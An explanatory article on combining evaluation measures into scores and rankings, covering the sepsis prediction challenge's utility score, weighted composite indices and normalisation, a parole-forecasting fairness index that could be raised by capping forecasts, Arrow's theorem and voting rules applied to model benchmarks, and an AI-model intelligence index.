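The first forecaster scores higher on accuracy by marking a small area where burglaries are dense. The second scores higher on efficiency and captures more than twice as many burglaries. If both had to mark the same area, the two indices would rank them the same way, because each would depend only on n. A police force that knows how much ground it can patrol should therefore fix the area before comparing forecasts. Neither index measures how many crimes the patrols would prevent.

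### Values chosen by the designers

Small choices about the values in a custom score can have large effects. In the sepsis challenge, a false alarm scored −0.05 for each hour, and a correct alarm six hours before onset scored 1. An alarm at that point is therefore worthwhile if the probability of sepsis is at least 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. A nurse who has to respond to many false alarms might want a much higher threshold. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to reflect broad clinical realities and note that a hospital can substitute its own, but the official ranking used a single set for all three hospitals.

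Scoring every hour separately also matters. Suppose an algorithm raises one alarm six hours before onset and then stays silent. A doctor might start treatment immediately, and later alarms would then add nothing. The algorithm would still earn only 1 of the 17.5 points available, because the score would penalise its silence in each of the next nine hours. The score measures how well the hourly alarms match a schedule, which may differ from how much they help the patient.

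Sepsis researchers haven't agreed on how to account for time when evaluating prediction models. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes studies that test predictions a fixed number of hours before onset and others that use each patient's highest score before onset. A model that does well under one approach may do badly under the other. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names inconsistent validation as one reason hospitals have been slow to adopt these models.

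### Tuning to the score

*Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) shows how to train an algorithm for the challenge's score. It proves that maximising the score is the same as minimising a weighted count of wrong hourly decisions, where each hour's weight is the difference in value between an alarm and no alarm. The algorithm finished sixth, with a utility of 0.332.

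At the threshold with the highest utility, the algorithm raised at least one alarm for 45.1% of patients who never developed sepsis. Among the septic patients it detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, well outside the 12-hour window in which an alarm raises the score.

Hammoud and colleagues blame the scoring function. A decision at onset has 33 times the weight of one made more than 12 hours earlier, so raising a patient's risk score throughout the stay can improve the algorithm's result, as long as this also raises the risk score near onset. The data may also be partly responsible. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset, so the algorithm may have identified very ill patients without being able to predict when sepsis would begin.

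Some teams also fitted their algorithms too closely to the training patients. One entry scored 0.82 and 0.78 on the training data from A and B, but only 0.29 and 0.24 on new patients from the same hospitals. The winner's scores fell much less, from 0.54 and 0.52 to 0.43 at both hospitals. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) argues that the leading entries overfitted and that the contest needed stronger simple models for comparison. It relies on the published results and includes no new experiments, but the example model's lead over all five top entries at hospital C supports its argument.

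### Poor transfer

A scaled score can change from one hospital to another even if the algorithm performs identically in both. Suppose algorithm X earns 60% of the points available for septic patients and raises false alarms for four hours per non-septic patient. Algorithm Y earns 40% of the points and raises false alarms for one hour per non-septic patient. With 17.5 points available for each septic patient and a prevalence of π,

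Scaled score = share of points earned − 0.05 × false-alarm hours × (1 − π) / (17.5π)

| Prevalence of sepsis | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.26 |

When sepsis is rarer, fewer points can be gained and more patients can have false alarms, so the cautious algorithm ranks first. This change in ranking is correct if the assigned values are right, but AUROC would not reflect it.

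This may have happened at hospital C. Reyna and colleagues report that 8.8% of the training patients at A and 5.7% at B developed sepsis, but they give no figure for C. The area under the precision-recall curve tends to fall as an event becomes rarer. For Nirgudkar and Ding's model, it was 0.057 at A, 0.038 at B and 0.014 at C, even though the model's AUROC was highest at C. Sepsis was therefore probably less common at C, which would have made each false alarm count for more in the scaled score.

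A hospital can reduce these problems by choosing the threshold using data from its own patients, as long as it then scores the algorithm on different patients. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) compares utility and the F1 score across thresholds and chooses 0.3, where utility was 0.494. The hospital should also check the number of false alarms per day, the share of septic patients caught and the hours of warning, because two algorithms with the same utility can differ greatly on all three.

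## Combining several measures into one weighted score

The designers of the sepsis challenge could score alarms directly because they were willing to put a value on each one. When nobody can say what errors cost, analysts often average several performance measures into a weighted aggregate score instead. They work in five steps:

1. Choose the measures.
2. Align their directions, so that a higher number is better on all of them. An error rate e can become 1 − e, for example.
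3. Normalise the measures, which means rescaling them so that they can be added together.
4. Give each measure a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1.
5. Combine the normalised measures xⱼ, usually by adding them:

Score = Σ wⱼ xⱼ

Statisticians use the same steps to build composite indicators, such as indices that rank countries by quality of life. According to *Mixed frequency composite indicators for measuring public sentiment in the EU*, the resulting ranks can be sensitive to the choices made at any step.

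### Three ways to normalise

Measures come in different units and cover different ranges, so if the raw numbers were added, the measure with the largest numbers would dominate the score. Mazziotta (2024) lists several ways to remove the units, including replacing values with ranks. The table shows three methods that preserve the relative distances between models.

| Method | Formula (higher is better) | What the scale depends on |
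|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − worst) / (best − worst) | The best and worst candidates |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | All the candidates |
| Fixed anchors | (x − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor) | Two values the analyst chose in advance |

With min-max and z-scores, adding or removing a candidate can change every other model's score.

### How a losing model can change the winner

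Suppose a hospital compares models A, B and C on AUROC and on net benefit per 100 patients. It uses min-max scaling and gives the two measures equal weight. Someone then proposes a fourth model, D.

| Model | AUROC | Net benefit per 100 | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 12 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.84 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.70 | 8 | 0 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.83 | 2 | — | 0.464 |

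D can't rank first under any weights, because B is better on both measures. Yet adding D changes the hospital's choice from A to B. Before D was added, net benefit ranged from 8 to 12, so B's shortfall of 2 was half the scale. Adding D extends the range down to 2, which reduces the same shortfall to a fifth of the scale.

Adding D lowers the value of one extra unit of net benefit per 100 patients from 0.035 to 0.014 of AUROC in the score. B has 0.04 more AUROC than A but 2 fewer units of net benefit, so B scores higher than A whenever a unit is worth less than 0.02 of AUROC.

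Z-scores produce the same reversal. A leads by 0.78 to 0.51 without D, and B leads by 0.70 to 0.60 with D.

Removing models that are worse on both measures doesn't solve the problem. That would remove C as well as D, and min-max scaling would then give A and B each a score of 0 on one measure and 1 on the other, so they would tie.

Fixed anchors prevent a new candidate from changing the order of the others. The hospital could run the AUROC scale from 0.5, for a model that can't discriminate, to 1. If 20% of patients have the disease, perfect predictions would have a net benefit of 20 per 100, so the net benefit scale could run from 0 to 20. A would then beat B by 0.60 to 0.59, with or without D. But the anchors also affect how much net benefit makes up for a given loss of AUROC. If the prevalence were 30%, the upper anchor would be 30 and B would win by 0.507 to 0.500.

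### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the weights set the trade-off between measures, meaning how much of one is worth how much of another. *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, distinguishes this from the importance of a measure, which is how people often think of a weight. The statement "net benefit matters as much as AUROC" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much net benefit is worth a given amount of AUROC.

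Swing weighting bases each measure's weight on the value of improving from the worst candidate model's result to the best one's. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls it the critical element of the method, because it takes account of the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. The user imagines a model with the worst value on every measure and decides which single improvement, from worst to best, would be most valuable. That measure gets 100 points, and the user rates the other improvements relative to it.

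In the hospital's case, equal weights without D mean that raising AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84 is worth as much as raising net benefit from 8 to 12. Including D widens the range of net benefit to 2 to 12, which is 2.5 times as large. If the hospital's preferences have not changed and each unit of net benefit is equally valuable, the weights should change to 29% for AUROC and 71% for net benefit. A then wins by 0.918 to 0.857. The ranking reversed because the hospital kept equal weights after D widened the range of net benefit.

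### When a weighted sum represents a real preference

Even carefully chosen weights can't help if the user's preferences can't be expressed as a sum. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions under which they can be in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For three or more measures, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that when models differ only on some of the measures, whichever those are, the user's preference between them must not depend on the values they share on the rest.

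If this holds for every group, along with some technical conditions such as continuity, there are functions vⱼ for which the user always prefers the model with the higher

V = Σ wⱼ vⱼ(xⱼ)

With only two measures, anyone who wants more of both passes this test, so Keeney and Raiffa also require a condition on how the trade-off between the measures varies.

Regret is a weighted sum of this kind. Each additional false positive adds the same amount however many false negatives there are, and the weights come from the costs of the errors.

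A nurse choosing among sepsis alarms may accept less warning in exchange for catching more cases when false alarms are rare. When there are dozens of false alarms a day, the nurse takes longer to reach each patient and may insist on more warning. The trade-off between warning time and cases caught would then depend on the number of false alarms, and no weighted sum of the three measures could represent it.

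The functions vⱼ can also be curved. Min-max scaling makes them straight lines, so a rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.95. A user who values these two gains differently would need to transform the measure nonlinearly before weighting it.

Adding AUROC to calibration error has no such basis by default. Tests S and T tie on both measures, so any formula that uses only those two gives them the same score, even though the right choice between them depends on the surgeon's decision threshold. Changing the weights can't fix this, because neither measure takes that threshold into account.

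The same reasoning applies to the hospital's four models. If the hospital calculated net benefit at its own threshold, A is the best model for it, and AUROC doesn't belong in the score because net benefit already reflects how well each model discriminates at that threshold. Regret averaged over other hospitals' thresholds would measure how well the models would serve those hospitals more directly than AUROC does.

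### Geometric means and TOPSIS

A weighted sum lets a very good result on one measure make up for a very bad result on another. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) call this a compensatory approach and contrast it with the geometric mean, which compensates only partly, and the minimum, which does not compensate at all. With equal weights, the geometric mean of two measures is the square root of their product.

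| Model's normalised scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The geometric mean is the right choice when a model's value is the product of its measures. Suppose an alarm's value is the share of patients it catches multiplied by the hours of treatment each of them gains. The geometric mean then ranks alarms correctly, while the arithmetic mean may not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so these preferences still meet Keeney and Raiffa's conditions.

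Changing a measure's units multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same number, so it does not change their ranking. The hospital could therefore skip normalisation and use the raw values, which give A a score of 3.10 and B a score of 2.90 regardless of which other models are compared. However, the method needs positive numbers and a meaningful zero, and net benefit can be negative.

Combining a geometric mean with min-max scaling removes this advantage. Adding D would still make B the winner, and any model that came last on even one measure would score zero overall.

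TOPSIS, which Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon introduced in 1981, ranks models by distance instead. The analyst divides each measure by the square root of the sum of its squared values and multiplies by the weights. The next step is to construct an ideal point with the best value on every measure and a worst point with the worst values. With d⁺ as a model's straight-line distance from the ideal point and d⁻ as its distance from the worst point,

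TOPSIS score = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

With equal weights, A scores 0.89 to B's 0.57 without D, and 0.96 to 0.80 with D. A's lead is large because the AUROC values differ little relative to their size, so most of the distance comes from net benefit. The scaling and both reference points depend on which models are compared, so adding a model can reverse a TOPSIS ranking in other cases. TOPSIS also needs the same judgements about weights as a weighted sum, and the trade-offs it implies between measures are harder to see.

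### Hidden weights in a cervical cancer study

Even when every measure gets the same weight, the choice of measures determines how much each aspect of performance counts in the score. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared nine neural networks on sorting 4,049 images of cervical cells into five types. They ranked the networks by the average of eight measures after min-max scaling.

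| Group | Measures | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Accuracy, F1 score, AUROC | 3/8 |
| Reliability and loss | Calibration error, calibration error in the worst class, area under the risk-coverage curve, Brier score, log loss | 5/8 |

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as more of the network's least confident cases are referred to a person. Albzour and Lam gave each measure a weight of one eighth to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability. They had chosen five measures of reliability and loss and three of discrimination, so reliability and loss received five eighths of the weight. The two groups overlap, though, because the Brier score and log loss also reward discrimination.

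The same thing happens in country indices. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives equal weight to 166 indicators, of which 57 concern the environment, so the environment has an "embedded weight" of 34%.

Some measures repeat each other, which counts the same quality twice. In the cervical cell study, accuracy and the F1 score were identical to three decimal places for eight of the nine networks and differed by 0.001 for the ninth. Together they gave one quality a quarter of the total weight. Dropping either one swapped the networks in third and fourth place.

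Measures of fit can overlap completely. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, explain that researchers who model people's choices routinely report AIC, BIC and adjusted rho-squared, all of which come from the log-likelihood. With ℓ₀ as the log-likelihood of random guessing, the definitions give

Adjusted rho-squared = 1 − (ℓ − k) / ℓ₀ = 1 + AIC / (2ℓ₀)

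For models of the same data, ℓ₀ is a fixed negative number, so adjusted rho-squared is a linear function of AIC. If both are min-max scaled so that better models score higher, they are equal for every model, and including both doubles the weight of AIC.

An analyst can reduce double counting by grouping measures of the same quality, weighting each group, and dividing that weight among the group's measures. Measures don't need to share a group just because they are correlated. For example, accuracy and running time might be correlated across a set of models, but a user could still care about each separately.

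### Stated weights and actual influence

A measure's influence on a ranking also depends on how much the candidates differ on it. In the cervical cell study, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 91.3%, while the other eight networks ranged from 96.8% to 98.2%. Min-max scaling therefore put those eight in the top fifth of the accuracy scale, but their scaled scores for worst-class calibration error ranged from 0 to 1. Among the eight, differences in worst-class calibration error could thus change the weighted score about five times as much as differences in accuracy, although both measures had a weight of one eighth.

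Recomputing the scores from the published, rounded figures without EfficientNet-B0 leaves the top four in the same order but probably switches fifth and sixth place. Swin-Tiny stays first because it was best or tied for best on every measure except worst-class calibration error.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, measure influence with the correlation ratio:

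Influence of measure j = Var(E[score | xⱼ]) / Var(score)

A measure's influence on the weighted score is the expected proportional fall in the variance of the scores if every model had the same value on that measure. For uncorrelated measures, influence is proportional to the squared weight times the measure's variance. If two such measures have equal weights and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, it has 80% of the influence.

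Correlation between the measures also complicates weighting. Becker and colleagues examined an index of how well 58 countries govern their oil, gas and mining industries. Its designers considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other components.

| Component | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.303 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.276 |
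| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.211 |
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.209 |

Countries with good reporting practices also tend to have good safeguards, so the two components have similar influence despite their different weights. Safeguards would need a negative weight for the influence to match the stated weights. Another index gives each of its seven components a weight of 0.143, but their shares of influence ranged from 0.017 to 0.235. The component with the least influence, international peace and security, was negatively correlated with the others.

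A measure can have little influence on the ranking without its weight being wrong. If all the candidate models take the same time to run, running time can't affect the ranking, however much the user cares about it. A user who has obtained weights by asking about trade-offs shouldn't change them to give a measure a chosen level of influence. Becker and colleagues advise against applying their adjusted weights blindly. The calculation is more useful for checking which measures most affect the ranking.

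### A contest with an accuracy-and-fairness index

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, which had run the Portland crime contest, asked teams to forecast whether people on parole in Georgia would be arrested for a new offence. It ranked the forecasts by Brier score and gave separate prizes for an index that combined accuracy with racial fairness. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, give the formula:

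Index = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR_Black − FPR_white|)

Here FPR is the false positive rate at a 50% threshold. The institute penalised racial gaps in this rate because wrongly labelling people as high-risk can lead to excessive supervision, which has been linked to worse outcomes.

The two rankings had different winners for men in their third year on parole. The first two columns of numbers are the National Institute of Justice's official scores, and the last is calculated from them.

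| Team | Brier score | Index | Implied gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS Institute | 0.1490 | 0.8510 | About 0 |
| IdleSpeculation | 0.1463 | 0.8504 | 0.4 points |
| TrueFit | 0.1472 | 0.8502 | 0.3 points |

SAS Institute was third on the Brier score and first on the index. The formula has no explicit weights, but it still determines how much the racial gap counts relative to the Brier score. At a Brier score of 0.15, one percentage point of racial gap has the same effect on the index as a rise of 0.0085 in the Brier score. The Brier scores of the five best large teams were within 0.0044 of one another, so a racial gap of about half a point could outweigh any difference in accuracy among them.

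Mohler and Porter found that they could raise the index simply by lowering every forecast of 50% or more to 49.99%. Nobody then counts as a predicted reoffender, so both false positive rates are zero. In their test on first-year data, a linear regression had a Brier score of 0.192 and an index of 0.793. Capping its forecasts left the Brier score at 0.192 and raised the index to 0.808, as high as that of any other method they tried.

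Porter and Mohler (2022) used the cap in the contest for their forecasts about women. In *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, they report a first-year Brier score of 0.1554, which was outside the top five for large teams, but their index of 0.8446 won first place.

The cap removes the gap only at the 50% cutoff. At a cutoff of 30%, the linear regression's false positive rate was 48.5% for Black people and 35.4% for white people. Capping at 49.99% doesn't change who is above 30%, so an agency using the 30% cutoff would still have the same 13-point gap. Capping just below 30% would remove the gap but raise the Brier score to about 0.202.

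Optimizing for the index also lowered some teams' accuracy rankings. Wheeler estimates in *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* that adjusting forecasts for fairness raised the MCHawks team's first-round Brier scores by 0.001 to 0.002. Without the adjustment, the team would have come third or fourth among the small teams. It came second and third on the fairness index in that round, but only first place won a prize in that category (Wheeler, 2021, *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*).

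### A composite index of AI models

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine tests. Version 5, launched on October 27, 2026, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each. The table shows the leader on each test at launch.

| Test | Weight | Leader | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 Elo |
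| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (knowledge and hallucination) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
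| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in the overall index with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus led Astra by four points on FrontierCode 2.0, and Astra led Opus by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. These leads cancel in the index because the two tests have the same weight. For a user who needs only one of the abilities these tests measure, the score on that test is more useful than the index.

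Most of the tests report percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it with fixed anchors:

Normalised score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1

The company also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so new models don't change the scores of existing ones. The width of the range still acts as a hidden weight. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, but would add 1.5 if the range were 1,000 instead of 2,000.

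The choice of tests also matters. Version 5 dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three more. Artificial Analysis reports that these changes widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer lets others download, but the 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released them. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind the leader.

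Averaging success rates can be easier to justify than adding AUROC to calibration error. If the weights match the user's mix of tasks and each success is worth the same, the weighted sum is the expected value per task. Artificial Analysis moves towards this with separate indices for professions such as law and accounting, weighting abilities by how often they appear in real work. Its general index is harder to interpret this way because few people divide their work equally between its four categories.

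### Minimum requirements

Users who can't state a trade-off may still know the worst performance they would accept on some measures. They can discard every model that falls below any of these minimums, then choose the remaining model that does best on another measure. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests such minimums to stop strength on one criterion from making up for unacceptable weakness on another.

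If the hospital requires an AUROC of at least 0.75 and then maximises net benefit, it chooses A. Adding D doesn't change the choice, because whether a model meets a fixed minimum doesn't depend on the other candidates. The method also needs no normalisation.

The Intelligence Index leaves out price, so a user choosing between AI models can set a minimum score and take the cheapest model that meets it. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task in the index, GPT-6 Astra $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27. Among these three, a user who needs a score of at least 55 would choose GPT-6.1 Sol.

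The floors can decide the result just as weights do. If the hospital raises its AUROC requirement from 0.75 to 0.82, A drops out and B wins. A small difference in AUROC near the floor can outweigh a large difference in net benefit, and sampling noise alone may determine whether a model passes. Floors are easiest to defend when they come from a real limit, such as the number of false alarms that staff can handle. The hospital should set them before it sees the results. If a model narrowly misses one, the hospital should collect more data before rejecting it.

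## Combining rankings instead of scores

An analyst who can't put the measures on a common scale can rank the models on each measure and merge the rankings. Ranks don't need normalising, even when the measures are as different as log loss and running time. *What are the best Systems?* recommends this approach for comparing language systems, because averaging measures with different scales can lead to spurious conclusions. The methods for merging rankings come from voting theory, with measures as the voters and models as the candidates.

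### Four methods on one table

Suppose a hospital ranks models P, Q and R on five measures.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Brier score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Net benefit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running time | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory use | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A model's mean rank is the average of its places. Q has the best mean rank, 1.6, followed by P with 1.8 and R with 2.6. Jean-Charles de Borda's points system of 1781 gives the same order. With K models, it awards K − 1 points for first place, K − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last.

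The mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, averaged over opponents and measures. Q beats P on two measures out of five and R on all five, so its rate is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. P scores 0.6 and R scores 0.2. When there are no ties,

Mean win rate = (K − mean rank) / (K − 1)

so this method always ranks models as the mean rank does. Some researchers use "win rate" for the share of first places instead, and on that definition P leads.

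Pairwise majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet analysed in 1785, ranks one model above another if it is better on more measures. P beats both Q and R by three measures to two, and Q beats R on all five, so the order is P, Q, R.

In Kemeny's method, the analyst takes each possible order of the models, counts how many times a measure ranks a pair the other way round, and chooses the order with the fewest such disagreements. The order P, Q, R has four disagreements, the order Q, P, R has five, and the other four orders have more. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that whenever pairwise majority gives a complete ranking without ties or cycles, that ranking is also Kemeny's. The search becomes difficult with many models, since 15 models have about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

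The methods disagree about P and Q because of R. R ranks between them on running time and memory use, which moves P down an extra place on each. Without R, P wins under all four methods. The hospital could have avoided the conflict by removing R at the start, since Q is better than R on every measure.

### A cycle with three models and three measures

Pairwise majority doesn't always produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM, a benchmark that reports several measures for each language model. These are the results for three models on logic questions.

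| Model | Accuracy | Running time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Every model therefore loses to another by two measures to one. The models also tie on mean rank, because each has one first, one second and one third place. Kemeny's method leaves three orders tied, with four pairwise disagreements each.

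The example also shows how much information ranks discard. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower, a trade-off few users would accept.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of merging rankings must give up at least one of a few reasonable conditions. Suppose there are at least three models and a finite number of measures, at least two. No rule that uses only the rankings can satisfy all of these:

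- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: it always produces a complete ranking without cycles, though ties are allowed.
- Pareto: if every measure ranks X above Y, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of X and Y depends only on how each measure orders those two models.
- No dictator: there is no single measure such that the rule ranks X above Y whenever that measure does, whatever the other measures show.

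| Method | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Mean rank or mean win rate | Independence |
| Kemeny's method | Independence |
| Pairwise majority | Ordering |
| Pairwise majority, used only when the rankings can't form a cycle | Unrestricted domain |
| Choosing by one measure | No dictator |

The HELM cycle shows why Kemeny's method fails independence. Removing the middle model reverses the order of the other two models, whichever of the three tied rankings the analyst picks.

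Violations of independence are common in real benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 models that were most accurate on history questions and ordered them by mean rank on accuracy, time and length. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, partly because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

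### When the voters are measures

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule based on rankings alone can satisfy all the theorem's conditions for every possible set of rankings. This doesn't make every way of combining measures unreasonable, a point that *Electoral Systems Used around the World* (2016) makes about elections. Some of the conditions matter less when the rankings come from measures than when they come from people.

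Performance measures, unlike voters, have no right to a say in the choice. If the hospital cares only about net benefit, it can choose a model by that measure alone, even though this makes net benefit what voting theory calls a dictator.

Even when each measure gets one vote, the choice of measures affects how much each aspect of a model counts, as it does in a weighted score. In the hospital's table, P beats Q by three votes to two because three measures concern predictive performance and two concern computing costs. Dropping AUROC, which overlaps with net benefit, would leave P and Q tied.

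The rankings that measures produce are also far from arbitrary. Pairwise majority can't form a cycle if the number of measures is odd and the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every measure, performance gets worse with distance from that measure's best model in either direction. On HELM's questions about ageing, for example, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, another gave the shortest answers and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. The rankings are single-peaked if the second version of GPT-4 is placed in the middle, and that version beats each of the other models on two of the three measures.

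Gordienko and colleagues checked how often this happens across 83 sets of three to nine models and all 57 subjects.

| Measures combined | Single-peaked | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The accuracy measures agree, as expected, because they are near-duplicates that differ mainly in how strictly they compare an answer's text with the correct one. The last row is the best guide for someone whose measures capture different qualities. Cycles are uncommon in these small sets of models, but a large set has many more chances to contain one. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects when they compared all the models in the benchmark.

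They recommend a procedure for dealing with this:

1. Check whether pairwise majority gives a ranking without cycles, and use that ranking if it does.
2. If it doesn't, look for a model that beats every other model.
3. If there is none, keep the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Choose within that group by whatever matters most in the application.

Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. The third step shortened the list for 18 of the remaining 19.

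### Comparable scores and their price

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves. If a point on one measure is worth as much as a point on another, the analyst can add the points. The total always gives a ranking, and on a fixed scale a new model can't change the order of the others. But someone has to decide how much of one measure is worth a given amount of another, and people use ranks to avoid that judgement. Min-max scaling requires the same judgement, and a new model can still change the order of the others, as the hospital's fourth model showed.

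Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2023), in *VOTE’N’RANK*, tested how often adding a system changes the order of two others, using results for 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language tasks. In each of 50 runs, they started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. The order of the first two never changed under average scores. It changed an average of 8.0 times per run under Borda's points and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which scores each system by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it.

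The choice of voting rule also greatly changed the rank of the human baseline. Humans ranked 15th by average score but second by the number of tasks on which they came first. Both ranks are correct, because average score describes typical performance and the number of first places describes how often a system leads.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

The same problem arises in benchmarks with many tasks, where each task acts as a voter. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the easier it is to change the overall ranking.

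One study tested 11 benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate. For each benchmark, the researchers kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the additional models that would most change their order. In more than half the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This should preserve the order of the models on a task but shrink the gaps between them, so the task has less influence on the average. Diversity in the next table is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

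| Benchmark | Diversity of tasks | Share of model pairs that could change order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

The correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Zhang and Hardt's plots include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which may strengthen the correlations. They also searched for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary update would usually do less harm.

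The trade-off doesn't justify removing diverse tasks, because a benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable but the copies would add no information.

### Kemeny's method on medical reports

In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction from Narrative Medical Reports*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 language models could extract facts such as tumour size from pathology and radiology reports. They ran each model with six ways of writing the prompt on seven sets of reports, for a total of 630 experiments. Because the performance measure depended on the fact being extracted (accuracy for numbers, for example, and a similarity score for free text), they ranked the combinations of model and prompt on each fact. They then merged the rankings with Kemeny's method, first within each set of reports and then across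 the sets.

Mistral Small came first overall, although Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly higher average score.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval | Sets of reports led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.90 | 2 |
| Mistral Small | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 2 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that no model had a significant advantage. The disagreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. A hospital could reasonably choose based on cost, which may favor Mistral Small because it has 24 billion parameters, compared with Llama 4 Maverick's 402 billion.

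### Seven methods on knowledge graphs

*When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) compares Borda's points with six methods that use the scores, including TOPSIS and the average of z-scores. The models it ranks fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations such as "Paris is the capital of France". It ranks 20 models on naming the missing item in a fact, using five datasets, and 12 models on naming the missing relation, using six.

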